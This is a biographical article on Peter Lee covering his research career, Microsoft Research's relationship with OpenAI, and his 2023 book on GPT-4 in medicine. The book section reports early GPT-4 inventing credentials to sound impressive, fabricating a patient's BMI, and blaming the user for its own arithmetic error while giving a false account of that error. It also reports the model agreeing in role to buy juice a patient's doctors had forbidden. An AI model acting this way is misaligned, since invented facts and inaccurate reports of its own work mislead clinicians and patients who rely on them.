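# Peter Lee: leadership of Microsoft Research and public views on AI

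## Lee's career from Carnegie Mellon and DARPA to Microsoft

Peter Lee is an American computer scientist who spent 16 years at Microsoft and led its research division, Microsoft Research, until March 2026. Microsoft founded the division in 1991 for basic and applied research in computing. The division has laboratories in several countries, including the United States, Britain, China and India. Before Microsoft, Lee was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then ran an office at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US Department of Defense.

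Lee's views on AI carry weight largely because of the positions Lee has held. Lee ran Microsoft's laboratories while the company, as GeekWire reported, raised its total investment in OpenAI, a separate firm, to more than $10 billion. OpenAI builds large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then converse, answer questions and write. It released GPT-4, one such model, in March 2023. Microsoft lists Lee among staff who had early access to it under the codename Davinci3, and Lee later co-wrote a book about its uses in medicine. Lee has also testified before committees of both houses of Congress and served on President Obama's commission on cybersecurity. However, Lee spoke for most of that time as an executive of a company that sells AI, and much of the career record comes from Microsoft's biographies or Lee's own recollections.

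### Carnegie Mellon and proof-carrying code

Lee finished a doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1987 and joined Carnegie Mellon the same year. The thesis was about automatically generating compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Lee's later research stayed close to that subject and moved towards the practical question of how to know that a program is safe before running it.

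The worry is greatest when an operating system's kernel, the core program with access to all of a computer's memory, has to run code from a stranger. In the mid-1990s, engineers had several defences. They could have the kernel interpret the code and check each step, which was slow. They could add checks to the code itself, or require a safe programming language and a compiler they trusted. They could also accept only code with a digital signature, but a signature identifies the author and doesn't guarantee what the code does.

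Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, put the burden on the supplier instead. George Necula was Lee's doctoral student. Under their scheme, proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys the receiver's rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running anything. It works like this:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This contains a precondition (what the receiver promises will be true when the program starts, such as which memory addresses are readable), a set of logical axioms, and a procedure that turns any program into a formula.
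2. The supplier applies the procedure to the finished machine code, working back from the last instruction to the first. An instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address is readable, and one that writes adds the condition that it is writable. A branch adds a condition for each way the program might go. The resulting formula, the safety predicate, asserts that whenever the precondition holds, all these conditions hold too.
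3. The supplier proves the predicate, normally with the help of a theorem-proving program, and ships the proof along with the code.
4. The receiver computes the predicate afresh from the code that arrived and checks that the proof establishes exactly that predicate. If it does, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

Necula and Lee's small example makes the logic visible. Suppose a kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Writing r for the address of the tag, and leaving out a clause about valid 64-bit numbers, the precondition is:

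readable(r) ∧ readable(r + 8) ∧ (contents(r) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r + 8))

The user's program has seven instructions and adds one to the data word if the tag allows it. Its safety predicate requires that the tag and the data word be readable, and that the data word be writable whenever the tag is not zero. This follows almost immediately from the precondition. Without the instruction that tests the tag, the predicate would require the data word to be writable in every case. The precondition does not guarantee this, so no valid proof would exist.

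The same mechanism protects against tampering. Altering the code usually changes its predicate, so the old proof no longer fits, and an altered program can pass only if it still obeys the policy. The receiver also has little work to do, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code.

Their main experiment used packet filters, small routines that inspect each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four by hand and ran them on a record of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon. The filters with proofs ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters run by the standard interpreter, and about 25 percent faster than filters with added checks. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. For one of the filters, the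 time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, or roughly one second of the traffic they had measured, and after 28,000 packets when compared with the added checks, or roughly half a minute.

These programs were only 8 to 47 instructions long, and none contained a loop. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write invariants by hand. They named generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use, and warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length. The guarantee also covers only the policy, so a receiver who forgets to forbid something gets no protection from it.

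When Microsoft (2010) announced Lee's hiring, it credited him with the "co-development" of proof-carrying code, which seems fair. Necula and Lee wrote the 1996 paper together, and it won the Best Paper Award at the USENIX symposium on operating systems. The IT History Society's *George Ciprian Necula* credits Necula's thesis, written under Lee, with first describing the method.

Lee had by then moved into administration, first as Carnegie Mellon's vice provost for research and then as head of its computer science department. Sources disagree on the dates of the headship. The National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD* gives 2005 to 2008, but McCloskey (2007), in *CMU Goes Inside for New Computer Science Leader*, reported in June 2007 that Lee would take over from Jeannette Wing on 1 July. McCloskey's report is the better evidence because it was written at the time, and the longer span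 may include Lee's time as vice provost. Lee also chaired the board of the Computing Research Association, an umbrella body for the field, and Microsoft's *Peter Lee* lists them as a co-founder in 2008 of the association's Computing Community Consortium.

### DARPA and the red balloons

DARPA, then called ARPA, had paid for part of the work on proof-carrying code. Lee moved there from Carnegie Mellon and set up a new unit, the Transformational Convergence Technology Office. According to Repertoire's *Peter Lee, Ph.D., President of Microsoft Research, Elected to Mayo Clinic Board* (2025), the office built up the agency's working capabilities in machine learning, data science and computational social science, which uses large bodies of data to study human behaviour.

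The project from those years most often associated with Lee is the DARPA Network Challenge. On 5 December 2009, DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to whoever first reported all ten locations. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the problem impossible by conventional methods. DARPA wanted to know whether people connected only through the internet could solve it, and how they would sort true reports from false ones. In Popular Science's *MIT Harnesses Online Crowds to Beat Darpa Balloon Challenge* (2009), Lee described the question as "the establishment of trust in adversarial situations in social networks".

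Some teams in the balloon contest spread false sightings to slow their rivals, and somebody in Michigan launched a decoy balloon with an impostor DARPA official beside it. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, though the organisers had prepared for the contest to last several days. The team had allotted $4,000 of the prize to each balloon: $2,000 for the person who found it, $1,000 for the person who had invited the finder, $500 for the person who had invited that person, and $250 for the next person back, with the remainder going to charity. Members therefore gained by recruiting other searchers, who would have been competitors under an ordinary reward. DARPA (2010) found that the scheme reached almost 5,400 people in about 36 hours.

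Lee's part in the design is less clear. Regina Dugan, the agency's director, announced the contest, and DARPA (2011) called ten military officers on a fellowship there essential to its planning and execution. Lee directed the office whose staff explained the contest to reporters, and he spent the day of the contest next to the balloon in Union Square, San Francisco. When Microsoft announced his hiring, it said the hunt had mobilized "millions of people worldwide", but DARPA's estimate was about 350,000. Some teams' figures did exceed a million, but only because they counted everyone who had heard of the contest and might happen to notice a balloon.

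### A wrong guess about neural networks

Microsoft announced in July 2010 that Lee would become managing director of its laboratory at company headquarters in Redmond. He would report to Rick Rashid, who had founded Microsoft Research and still ran it. Lee started that autumn and soon received a briefing on a speech recognition project.

The project used neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust as the program works through examples. Li Deng and Alex Acero of Microsoft were working with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Ng of Stanford to stack these units in many layers. Lee told GeekWire in 2024 that he remembered thinking, "Wow, this is really ridiculous." He had watched researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including Hinton, struggle with neural networks years before, and most specialists then favored other statistical techniques.

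The method worked within months. In Xconomy's *The Future of Microsoft Research* (2013), Lee said the error rate had fallen from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight. These are round numbers from an executive with an interest in reporting success, but they imply roughly 30 to 50 percent fewer errors, in a field where Lee had expected nothing from the method. By the end of 2011, much of Microsoft's AI research had shifted to neural networks. In October 2012, Rashid spoke English to an audience in Tianjin while a Microsoft system repeated his words in Mandarin in an imitation of his voice. A version of the technology later went into Skype.

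Lee deserves neither credit for starting the project, which its researchers date to 2009, nor blame for holding it back. The earlier doubts about the approach were reasonable after two decades of disappointing results, but they did not take account of how conditions had changed. By 2013 Lee was attributing the success to large data sets and cloud computing as much as to better algorithms.

### The posts at Microsoft

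Sources give different dates for when Lee became head of Microsoft Research. Xconomy called Lee the "new boss" in November 2013, after Rashid's 22 years in charge, but GeekWire, reporting on the 2026 changes, dated Lee's leadership from September 2022. Microsoft's biographies list Lee's titles without dates. The two accounts could both be right if Lee held the top job twice, as the other evidence suggests.

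Lee's first period leading Microsoft Research began in 2013. In an interview with Xconomy, he argued for publishing more and complained that secrecy "seems to have become cool" in the industry. A few years earlier, Craig Mundie, then Microsoft's research and strategy chief, had pressed the laboratories to be less open. Lee also wanted researchers to choose more unusual problems. For example, he thought a team working on remote presence should ask whether musicians could play together at a distance, because a team that asked only about business meetings would only find ways to save on travel.

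From 2015 Lee had a narrower post as head of New Experiences and Technologies (NExT), a group meant to turn research into new and possibly disruptive products. According to a biography from that period on Edge, Lee oversaw the Asian laboratory and several special-project teams, which made up a large part of Microsoft Research but not all of it. The Org's *Peter Lee*, a copy of an older company biography, lists experimental undersea data centres among the efforts Lee promoted. Lee's work in health care also grew out of this period, and Lee became corporate vice president of a new organisation, Microsoft Healthcare.

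In 2020 Lee took charge of the laboratories again, along with NExT, health care and other young businesses, as corporate vice president for Research and Incubations. Microsoft's podcast list has an episode under that heading about the company's response to Covid-19, and me.sh's *Peter Lee*, another copied biography, describes the holder of that title as leading Microsoft Research. Lee therefore appears to have already been running Microsoft Research before becoming its president in September 2022. Stackforce, which reproduces a career profile, gives the same month for the new title. None of these copies is a strong source, and the 2020 date in particular could be off by some months.

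Lee was president of Microsoft Research for three and a half years. In March 2026 Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's global chief information security officer, took over the laboratories while keeping his security job. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a post covering the physical, biological and medical sciences. According to Lee, the new role was meant to reduce his management duties and give him more time for technical work, starting with AI simulations of patients, populations and laboratories for biomedical research.

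Lee was president of Microsoft Science for about half a year. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that he was leaving the company. Less than two weeks later, Lee told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he planned to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team in the new role of AI advisor. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream*, reported the same news the next day.

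Lee said the work will include applying AI to the physics of the car, getting departments to share their data, building financial and predictive models, and advising the team on how the sport's regulators might govern AI. Lee raced karts when young and admitted some disbelief at the offer. Lee also saw a similarity to hospitals, where trained people must make serious decisions quickly with too little information. Lee expected a one-year contract with an option for a second. The exact job title was still under discussion, and Mercedes had not commented when Herrera's report appeared.

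## Running Microsoft Research alongside OpenAI

When Lee took charge of Microsoft's laboratories again, around 2020, the company's biggest investment in AI was already in OpenAI. For the next six years, he had to decide what Microsoft Research should work on while OpenAI supplied the models that mattered most to Microsoft's products.

### Who decided on the partnership

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their first partnership in November 2016, when OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, its main computing platform. By early 2018 relations had cooled. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that he had seen no immediate breakthrough when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable processors.

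Scott changed his mind the following year. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches. GeekWire based this account on more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose those exhibits to support its case, so they are a partial record. Scott's email, however, had already become public in a separate antitrust case against Google.

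Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option for a second billion, and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until January 2023, when it added $10 billion. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with a 27 percent stake and rights to the technology until 2032. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new cloud capacity.

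Lee's part in this is unclear. The Korea Daily's *Peter Lee, Microsoft’s ‘secret weapon’ and AI pioneer, emphasizes Small Language Models* credits him with leading the internal technical review of OpenAI, but gives no date or conclusion for it. GeekWire's account of the arguments in 2018 and 2019 does not mention Lee, who was then working mainly on health care. The review may have been the testing of GPT-4 in late 2022, while Microsoft was negotiating the $10 billion investment. The timing fits, but this is a guess.

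### The demonstration and the secret tests

Gates had told OpenAI he would be impressed if a model could get the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit. About six months later, OpenAI brought an early version of GPT-4 to dinner at his house, and it answered most of the questions well.

Lee saw a similar demonstration from Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and described it in a podcast that Microsoft Research (2023) released the month GPT-4 launched. The model could score 5 out of 5 on the exam, but Lee was more impressed by its explanations when Brockman asked how it had reached its multiple-choice answers. The explanations used the word "because", traced a biological cause to its effects, and ruled out the other options on that basis. Lee regarded machine learning systems as "correlation machines", able to find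 that two things go together but not that one causes the other. Lee asked Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, where the causal analysis was coming from, and Horvitz had no idea.

An explanation in causal language is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model trained on biology texts could imitate the form of the many such explanations they contain. Lee later put the point more cautiously. When the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo asked in 2024 whether GPT-4's exam results demonstrated reasoning, Lee called it "still a difficult question".

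The demonstration did not convince Lee immediately, either. About two years later, in the podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he joked about "nine stages of AI grief", though he named only seven. He was first sceptical of what Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model could do. He then became annoyed, because he thought colleagues who admired it were being duped, and later concerned that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. He was amazed only when he used the model himself. He then worked intensely and lost sleep, felt chagrin at how hard the technology was to apply, and finally reached what he called enlightenment, meaning acceptance that there was no going back.

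Lee could bring only a few researchers into the project, and chose Sébastien Bubeck first. Bubeck, a mathematician, had spent a year trying to prove that GPT-type models could never reason. In a later conversation with Lee and Gates for Microsoft Research, Bubeck recalled bringing them a problem he thought no such model could solve. Gates suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it immediately.

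The secrecy was unusual for Microsoft Research, which does most of its work with outside partners, and Lee had argued in 2013 for publishing more. In *Keynote*, a talk at the first Microsoft Research Forum, he described working in secret for "several weeks" starting in late 2022. In the March 2023 podcast, however, he said the team had been studying GPT-4 for more than half a year. They could not discuss it publicly until OpenAI released it that March.

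The silence hampered safety research in particular. Microsoft had put some of its best specialists, many of them from Lee's laboratories, to work on safeguards for GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began to debate its safety, but the people at Microsoft who had been studying a stronger model could not take part. Lee called this "a somewhat difficult position". The silence also prevented outside specialists from looking for faults in the safeguards while Microsoft was designing them.

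In December 2022 Lee briefed Nadella and his deputies on the tests. By Lee's account, which The Information published the following year, Nadella interrupted him as he was explaining how impressed the researchers were. Nadella said OpenAI had built this with 250 people and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?"

Nadella had complained before that the company was slow to turn its AI research into products, according to one person cited in another report by The Information. His question was unfair as a comparison of talent, because Microsoft Research's 1,500 people worked on all of computing and OpenAI's 250 had the use of computing power that Microsoft had built for them. Horvitz gave a better explanation when he told GeekWire that Microsoft's researchers "hadn't fully grokked yet the power of the scale". They had not seen how far much the same methods would go with more data and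 computation.

### The Sparks paper

Microsoft Research published its findings in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Bubeck was the lead author and Lee was a co-author. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do anything a human mind can. The paper called GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023).

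The method was informal. Over several months the researchers made up tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, gave them to GPT-4 and judged what came back. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, described several:

- The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would be stable. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the closed laptop on top of them as a flat base for the rest.
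- They asked for a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck thought the result impressive both as mathematics and as verse.
- They asked for a program that would draw a unicorn, deleted the lines that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to make the picture a unicorn again. It put the horn back.

The unicorn is perhaps the most telling of these examples. GPT-4 might have seen code for drawing animals, but to repair the picture it had to work out which part was missing and where in the program it belonged. Even so, each example is a single striking success, and together they show little about how often GPT-4 failed at similar tasks or how much the wording of the request mattered.

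Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, accused large companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and pointed out that Microsoft's researchers admitted their approach was subjective and might not meet scientific standards. Outsiders also could not repeat the tests, because the researchers had used an early GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, so a foolish answer to the egg problem from that version would not count against the paper.

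Bubeck and Lee replied only about the title. They said they had been unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose a phrase they hoped would capture other researchers' imagination. Their explanation may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reproducibility. Lee later conceded that the paper was "somewhat edgy", because its authors could not explain where the system's abilities came from.

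### New work for the laboratories

In the March 2023 podcast, Lee pointed out that one of Microsoft Research's first three groups, in 1991, had worked on 3D graphics, and that by 2023 neither Microsoft nor Carnegie Mellon had a graphics research group. The research had been so successful that it had become ordinary infrastructure. Lee said the same had happened to compilers, their own former subject, and expected it to happen to large language models. In the keynote, Lee compared computer scientists to nineteenth-century biologists, who had to learn to use microscopes once they knew that cells come from other cells. For computer scientists, the new equipment was large data sets and many graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI.

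Lee went on to describe roughly five lines of AI research. Among them were small language models and the study of what models such as GPT-4 can do, including whether they can plan and reason about causes. Another dealt with AI's effects on society, including safeguards and longer-term questions about work and relationships. Researchers also studied how to get several models to work together, and Microsoft released a free tool for this called AutoGen. In one arrangement, one model solves a problem with a person while another looks for mistakes.

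In the fifth line, on specialisation, Lee wanted to know whether a model needs the equivalent of medical school to be useful in medicine. Microsoft's researchers found that GPT-4, with carefully written prompts, outperformed every existing specialist medical model. Another experiment suggested that specialised training could do damage, since a small amount of it erased what a model had learned about Harry Potter. Lee still considered the question unsettled.

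Microsoft Research also set up AI4Science, a laboratory that applies AI to the natural sciences. Lee presented it in the keynote as a response to what GPT-4 had changed, but Microsoft was already writing about AI4Science in July 2022, months before the date Lee gave for the start of the GPT-4 tests. In early work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Microsoft found a candidate battery electrolyte that combines sodium with lithium and might reduce the amount of lithium that batteries need. With the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute, it found candidate drug compounds that inhibit targets in tuberculosis and coronaviruses. The electrolyte and the compounds were still far from finished products.

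### The Phi models

GPT-4 was expensive to run, and Microsoft was putting it into nearly all its products. According to The Decoder's account of a 2023 report in The Information, which relied on one current and one former employee, Lee told many of the division's researchers to work on smaller, cheaper conversational models. He also reportedly set aside much of the division's stock of 2,000 Nvidia graphics processors for this work. The division had little more than one processor per researcher. By comparison, OpenAI had asked Microsoft in 2017 for 10,000 servers full of them for a single video game project.

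The best-known result was the Phi series, whose development Bubeck led. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, described the first model, phi-1, which wrote computer code. It had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their idea was that a small model wastes much of its capacity on bad examples, so they gave it good ones:

1. They used GPT-4 to help train a classifier, a program that could recognise code with high educational value.
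2. They ran the classifier over code from the web and kept the best of it, about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write textbooks and exercises, which added about 1 billion tokens.
4. They trained phi-1 on this material for four days on eight graphics processors, and gave it further training on coding exercises.

The tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and the score is the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a later paper on models that write and repair programs, set phi-1 beside its predecessors:

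| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B | July 2021 | 12 billion | 100 billion | 28.8% | not given |
| CodeGen-Mono | March 2022 | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% | 55.5% |

PaLM-Coder was about 400 times larger than phi-1 and was trained on about 110 times as much text. GPT-4 still did better than phi-1, and the test somewhat favored phi-1, which had been trained on short coding exercises similar to the test problems. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reported wider tests, in which phi-1.5, a model the same size as phi-1 but also trained for general language, matched models about five times larger on most benchmarks. In 2024 Lee told the JoongAng Ilbo that Phi-3 could outperform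 models ten times its size at reasoning and problem solving.

All these scores are low by today's standards, but the lesson about data was valuable. Phi was also useful to Microsoft's business. Lee said small models suited phones, farms without a connection to the cloud, and simple jobs where using a large model would be like hiring a Michelin chef to cook ramen. Phi did not end Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, at least at first, because the method for making phi-1 depended on two of OpenAI's models.

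### A theorem in favour of large models

Bubeck had earlier helped make the case for larger neural networks. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), he and Mark Sellke addressed an old puzzle: why neural networks typically have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. By classical reasoning, fitting n data points takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values that describe each point.

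Smoothness here means that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the output. Mathematicians measure it by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest change in output per unit of change in input. For a model with p parameters that fits noisy data closely, the theorem gives, up to a constant factor:

L ≥ √(nd / p)

For 1,000 pictures of 100 pixels each, n is 1,000 and d is 100. A model with 1,000 parameters might fit all the pictures, but, ignoring the constant, L would be at least √(100,000 / 1,000), or 10. This means that somewhere a slight change to a picture would move the output ten times as far. With 4,000 parameters, the lower limit falls to 5. It reaches 1 only at 100,000 parameters, a hundred times as many as fitting alone required.

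The proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a condition on how they are spread out which means, roughly, that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to the error measures commonly used in classification. The theorem also gives only a lower limit on the number of parameters a smooth model needs. Having more parameters does not guarantee smoothness, and the result does not imply that a larger language model will reason better.

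According to GeekWire, the paper nonetheless helped convince Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on data centres and processors. Lee called it a "major, major moment in this whole AI journey" and a "poster child" for the value of corporate research. The paper may have helped to justify later spending, but it cannot explain Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. It appeared in May 2021, nearly two years after that investment and two months after the second, and Scott's argument in 2019 had been about Google. Lee also had an obvious reason to like an account in which Microsoft Research supplied the theory behind Microsoft's most important investment.

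### Bubeck's departure and the end of AI Frontiers

In October 2024 Bubeck left for OpenAI, and GeekWire asked Microsoft whether it was in effect outsourcing its long-term AI research to its partner. Microsoft said it saw no such risk and cited its long history in the field, the Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models, the earlier large language model Megatron-Turing, and research into alternative designs for AI systems. This is a fair list of work in progress, but the Phi models were Bubeck's project, and the list does not show whether Microsoft would keep the people who could lead such work.

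Lee told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*, that a company laboratory harms its employer's business if it invents something truly disruptive, but is blamed for missing it if a competitor invents it first.

AI Frontiers was the group meant to keep Microsoft Research at the front of the field. According to its web page, *AI Frontiers*, the group was founded in October 2023, during Lee's presidency. It worked on Phi, AutoGen and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. John Langford, a machine learning researcher who helped found the group, wrote about its end in November 2026. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) thought that the group of about 50 had done pioneering work for its size. Langford was proud of the agents and of research on new model designs, one of which might match an ordinary model twice as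 large, judging by experiments at ByteDance.

Some of Langford's complaints do apply to Lee's years. Langford called computing power "an often-severe bottleneck". The founders of AI Frontiers had set it up because they believed research at Microsoft needed more organisation than was usual there. Even so, Langford knew of at least four separate efforts in the division to build the software for creating models, so Lee's laboratories were duplicating work.

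Langford's main grievance began in September 2026, when Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman. Nadella had announced in March, in Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, that the company was "doubling down" on Suleyman's effort to build advanced models. The new version of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* called the division "a natural fit", but Langford wrote that Suleyman's leadership team believed in making models larger and was "aggressively" uninterested in research, and that nobody there seemed to want the group. He left, and thought the other founding leaders had reached much the same conclusion.

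Langford's account gives only one side of a dispute he had just lost. He did not blame Lee, who had handed over the laboratories six months before the transfer. Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but doubted that anything he invented there would reach a product. He also feared that researchers there could no longer expect good things to follow from good work.

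## The 2023 book on GPT-4 in medicine and how its predictions fared

While Bubeck's team was testing GPT-4 on tasks such as writing proofs and drawing unicorns, Lee was testing it on medicine. Microsoft and OpenAI had assigned him to work out how the unreleased model and later ones like it might affect health care and medical research. In the resulting book for general readers, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, Lee, Goldberg and Kohane (2023) predicted that GPT-4 would change almost every part of medicine and warned that it made dangerous mistakes. Trials published since then make it possible to check some of the predictions.

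### How the book came about

In the first chapter, Lee describes using GPT-4 every day in the months before its release, over thousands of chat sessions. Lee is not a doctor, and in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast recalled quickly feeling "in way over my head". The first person Lee called for help was Isaac Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Kohane knew Lee as a sober judge of technology, but thought the description of GPT-4 sounded like science fiction.

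The idea for the book came after ChatGPT's release. Within days of the release, a colleague who ran a clinic told Lee that its receptionist was already using ChatGPT to write notes to patients after their visits. Lee and Kohane knew about the errors such systems made, so they wanted to explain what the systems could and could not do. Kohane feared that two professors would write something unreadable, so he recruited Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist who had just left Bloomberg News. The authors finished on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, according to Lee's epilogue as cited in *new book on chatgpt in medicine* (Greenspun, 2023). The book came out a month later.

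The authors say that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard Medical School had no editorial control, but Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the foreword and Kevin Scott of Microsoft wrote a closing piece.

### Smarter and dumber

Lee wrote the first three chapters and called GPT-4 "both smarter and dumber than any person you've ever met". In Lee's tests, it correctly answered more than 90 percent of US medical licensing exam questions but could fail at simple arithmetic. Lee concluded that it should work in partnership with clinicians and that people must always review its output.

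Kohane and Goldberg gave other reasons for the same conclusion. In his chapter on testing, as Greenspun summarises it, Kohane pointed out that a clinical trial examines a product for one narrow use, while people could ask GPT-4 almost anything. A trial therefore couldn't justify approving it for all of medicine, any more than it could justify approving an individual doctor. Goldberg expected people who already searched for their symptoms on Google to become heavy users of GPT-4, and worried about leaving them to use it alone.

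In his third chapter, Lee asked whether GPT-4 understands what it writes. He gave it test questions that researchers had designed to expose a lack of common sense, moral judgement or insight into other people's beliefs, and reported that it answered them all acceptably. He concluded only that the tests "fail to prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding", and suggested that whether it understands might not matter for medicine.

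### The model that objected to playing Kohane

The book opens with an experiment from autumn 2022. Kohane had written an article about caring for his 90-year-old mother, who had heart failure, using an internet-connected scale and a simple algorithm that tracked her fluid balance. Lee gave the article to the early model, Davinci3, and proposed that it play Kohane so that his mother could talk with her son.

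Davinci3 answered that this would be "very risky and ethically questionable". It asked what would happen if the mother needed her son's real attention, or found out and felt betrayed, and suggested reminding them to call each other. When Lee asked it to play along anyway, it did so "only as an experiment" and afterwards repeated its objection: "I think that Zak and his mother deserve better than that."

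Lee called this a scolding and wrote that it had made them a better person. The episode is weaker evidence of good judgement than that suggests, because the model complied as soon as Lee insisted. Lee, playing the mother, then asked for orange juice and mentioned that her doctors did not want her to drink it. The model, playing her son, agreed to buy some. When Lee retold the story in 2025 to introduce the podcast series, they included the scolding but left out the model's compliance. The released version of GPT-4 simply accepted the role, with a reminder that it was an AI.

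Kohane was less impressed by the model's apparent empathy. He told Lee that some of the most popular doctors are very empathetic but are not the best doctors.

### Hallucination and checking by a second session

A language model hallucinates when it states invented information as fact. Lee's first example came from a conversation about metformin, a diabetes drug. Asked how it knew so much, Davinci3 claimed a master's degree in public health, volunteer work with diabetes charities and a family history of the disease. When Lee challenged the degree, it replied that it had been "just messing around, trying to sound impressive".

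In a second example, closer to medical practice, Lee gave Davinci3 the transcript of a visit by a 20-year-old runner with an eating disorder and asked for the doctor's note. The note listed her body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, as 14.8. The transcript included her height but not her weight. An index of 14.8 would mean she weighed about 89 pounds, which is plausible for such a patient, so a busy doctor could easily miss that the figure was made up.

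Lee proposed using the model to check itself:

1. One session of GPT-4 writes the note or answers the question.
2. The user opens a separate session, because within a single session the model tends to defend what it has already written.
3. The user gives the new session both the source material and the draft, and asks for every fact in the draft that the source does not contain.
4. A person reviews the list and decides what to correct.

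The same procedure works on a note that a doctor wrote. Lee imagined adding an "AI verifier" to the usual group of doctor, patient and AI assistant to check all three.

In the runner's case, the new session flagged the body mass index as missing from the transcript. But its response attributed the figure to a measurement or estimate by the clinician, and recommended that the note say so. A doctor who followed this advice would have recorded a false source for an invented number. The session could compare the note with the transcript, but it had no scale or patient record to check the patient's weight against.

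Kohane's example exposes a different weakness. He gave GPT-4 a patient's salt intake and systolic blood pressure on ten days and asked how strongly they were correlated. The usual measure is Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. With x for salt, y for blood pressure, and a bar for an average, the formula is:

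r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For Kohane's figures this gives 23,854 / √(824,221 × 732.2), or 0.97. GPT-4 gave 0.88. When Kohane questioned the result, it suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly or used another formula. It acknowledged the error only after he pasted in the output of a statistics program, and attributed it to failing to square one term in the sum of squared deviations.

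That explanation cannot be right. With these figures, leaving a deviation unsquared would reduce the number under the root, or in one case barely change it, so the answer would have been 0.97 or higher. Lee allowed in the book that the model might have made up its reason, but in the March 2023 Microsoft Research podcast he said the model kept forgetting to square a term.

Lee went straight from this story to the habit of having a second instance of GPT-4, which seemed "less attached to its own answers", review the first. But Kohane had found the error with ordinary software. A second session might have recalculated correctly, but it would have been the same model with the same weakness at arithmetic, so a calculator is a better check for sums.

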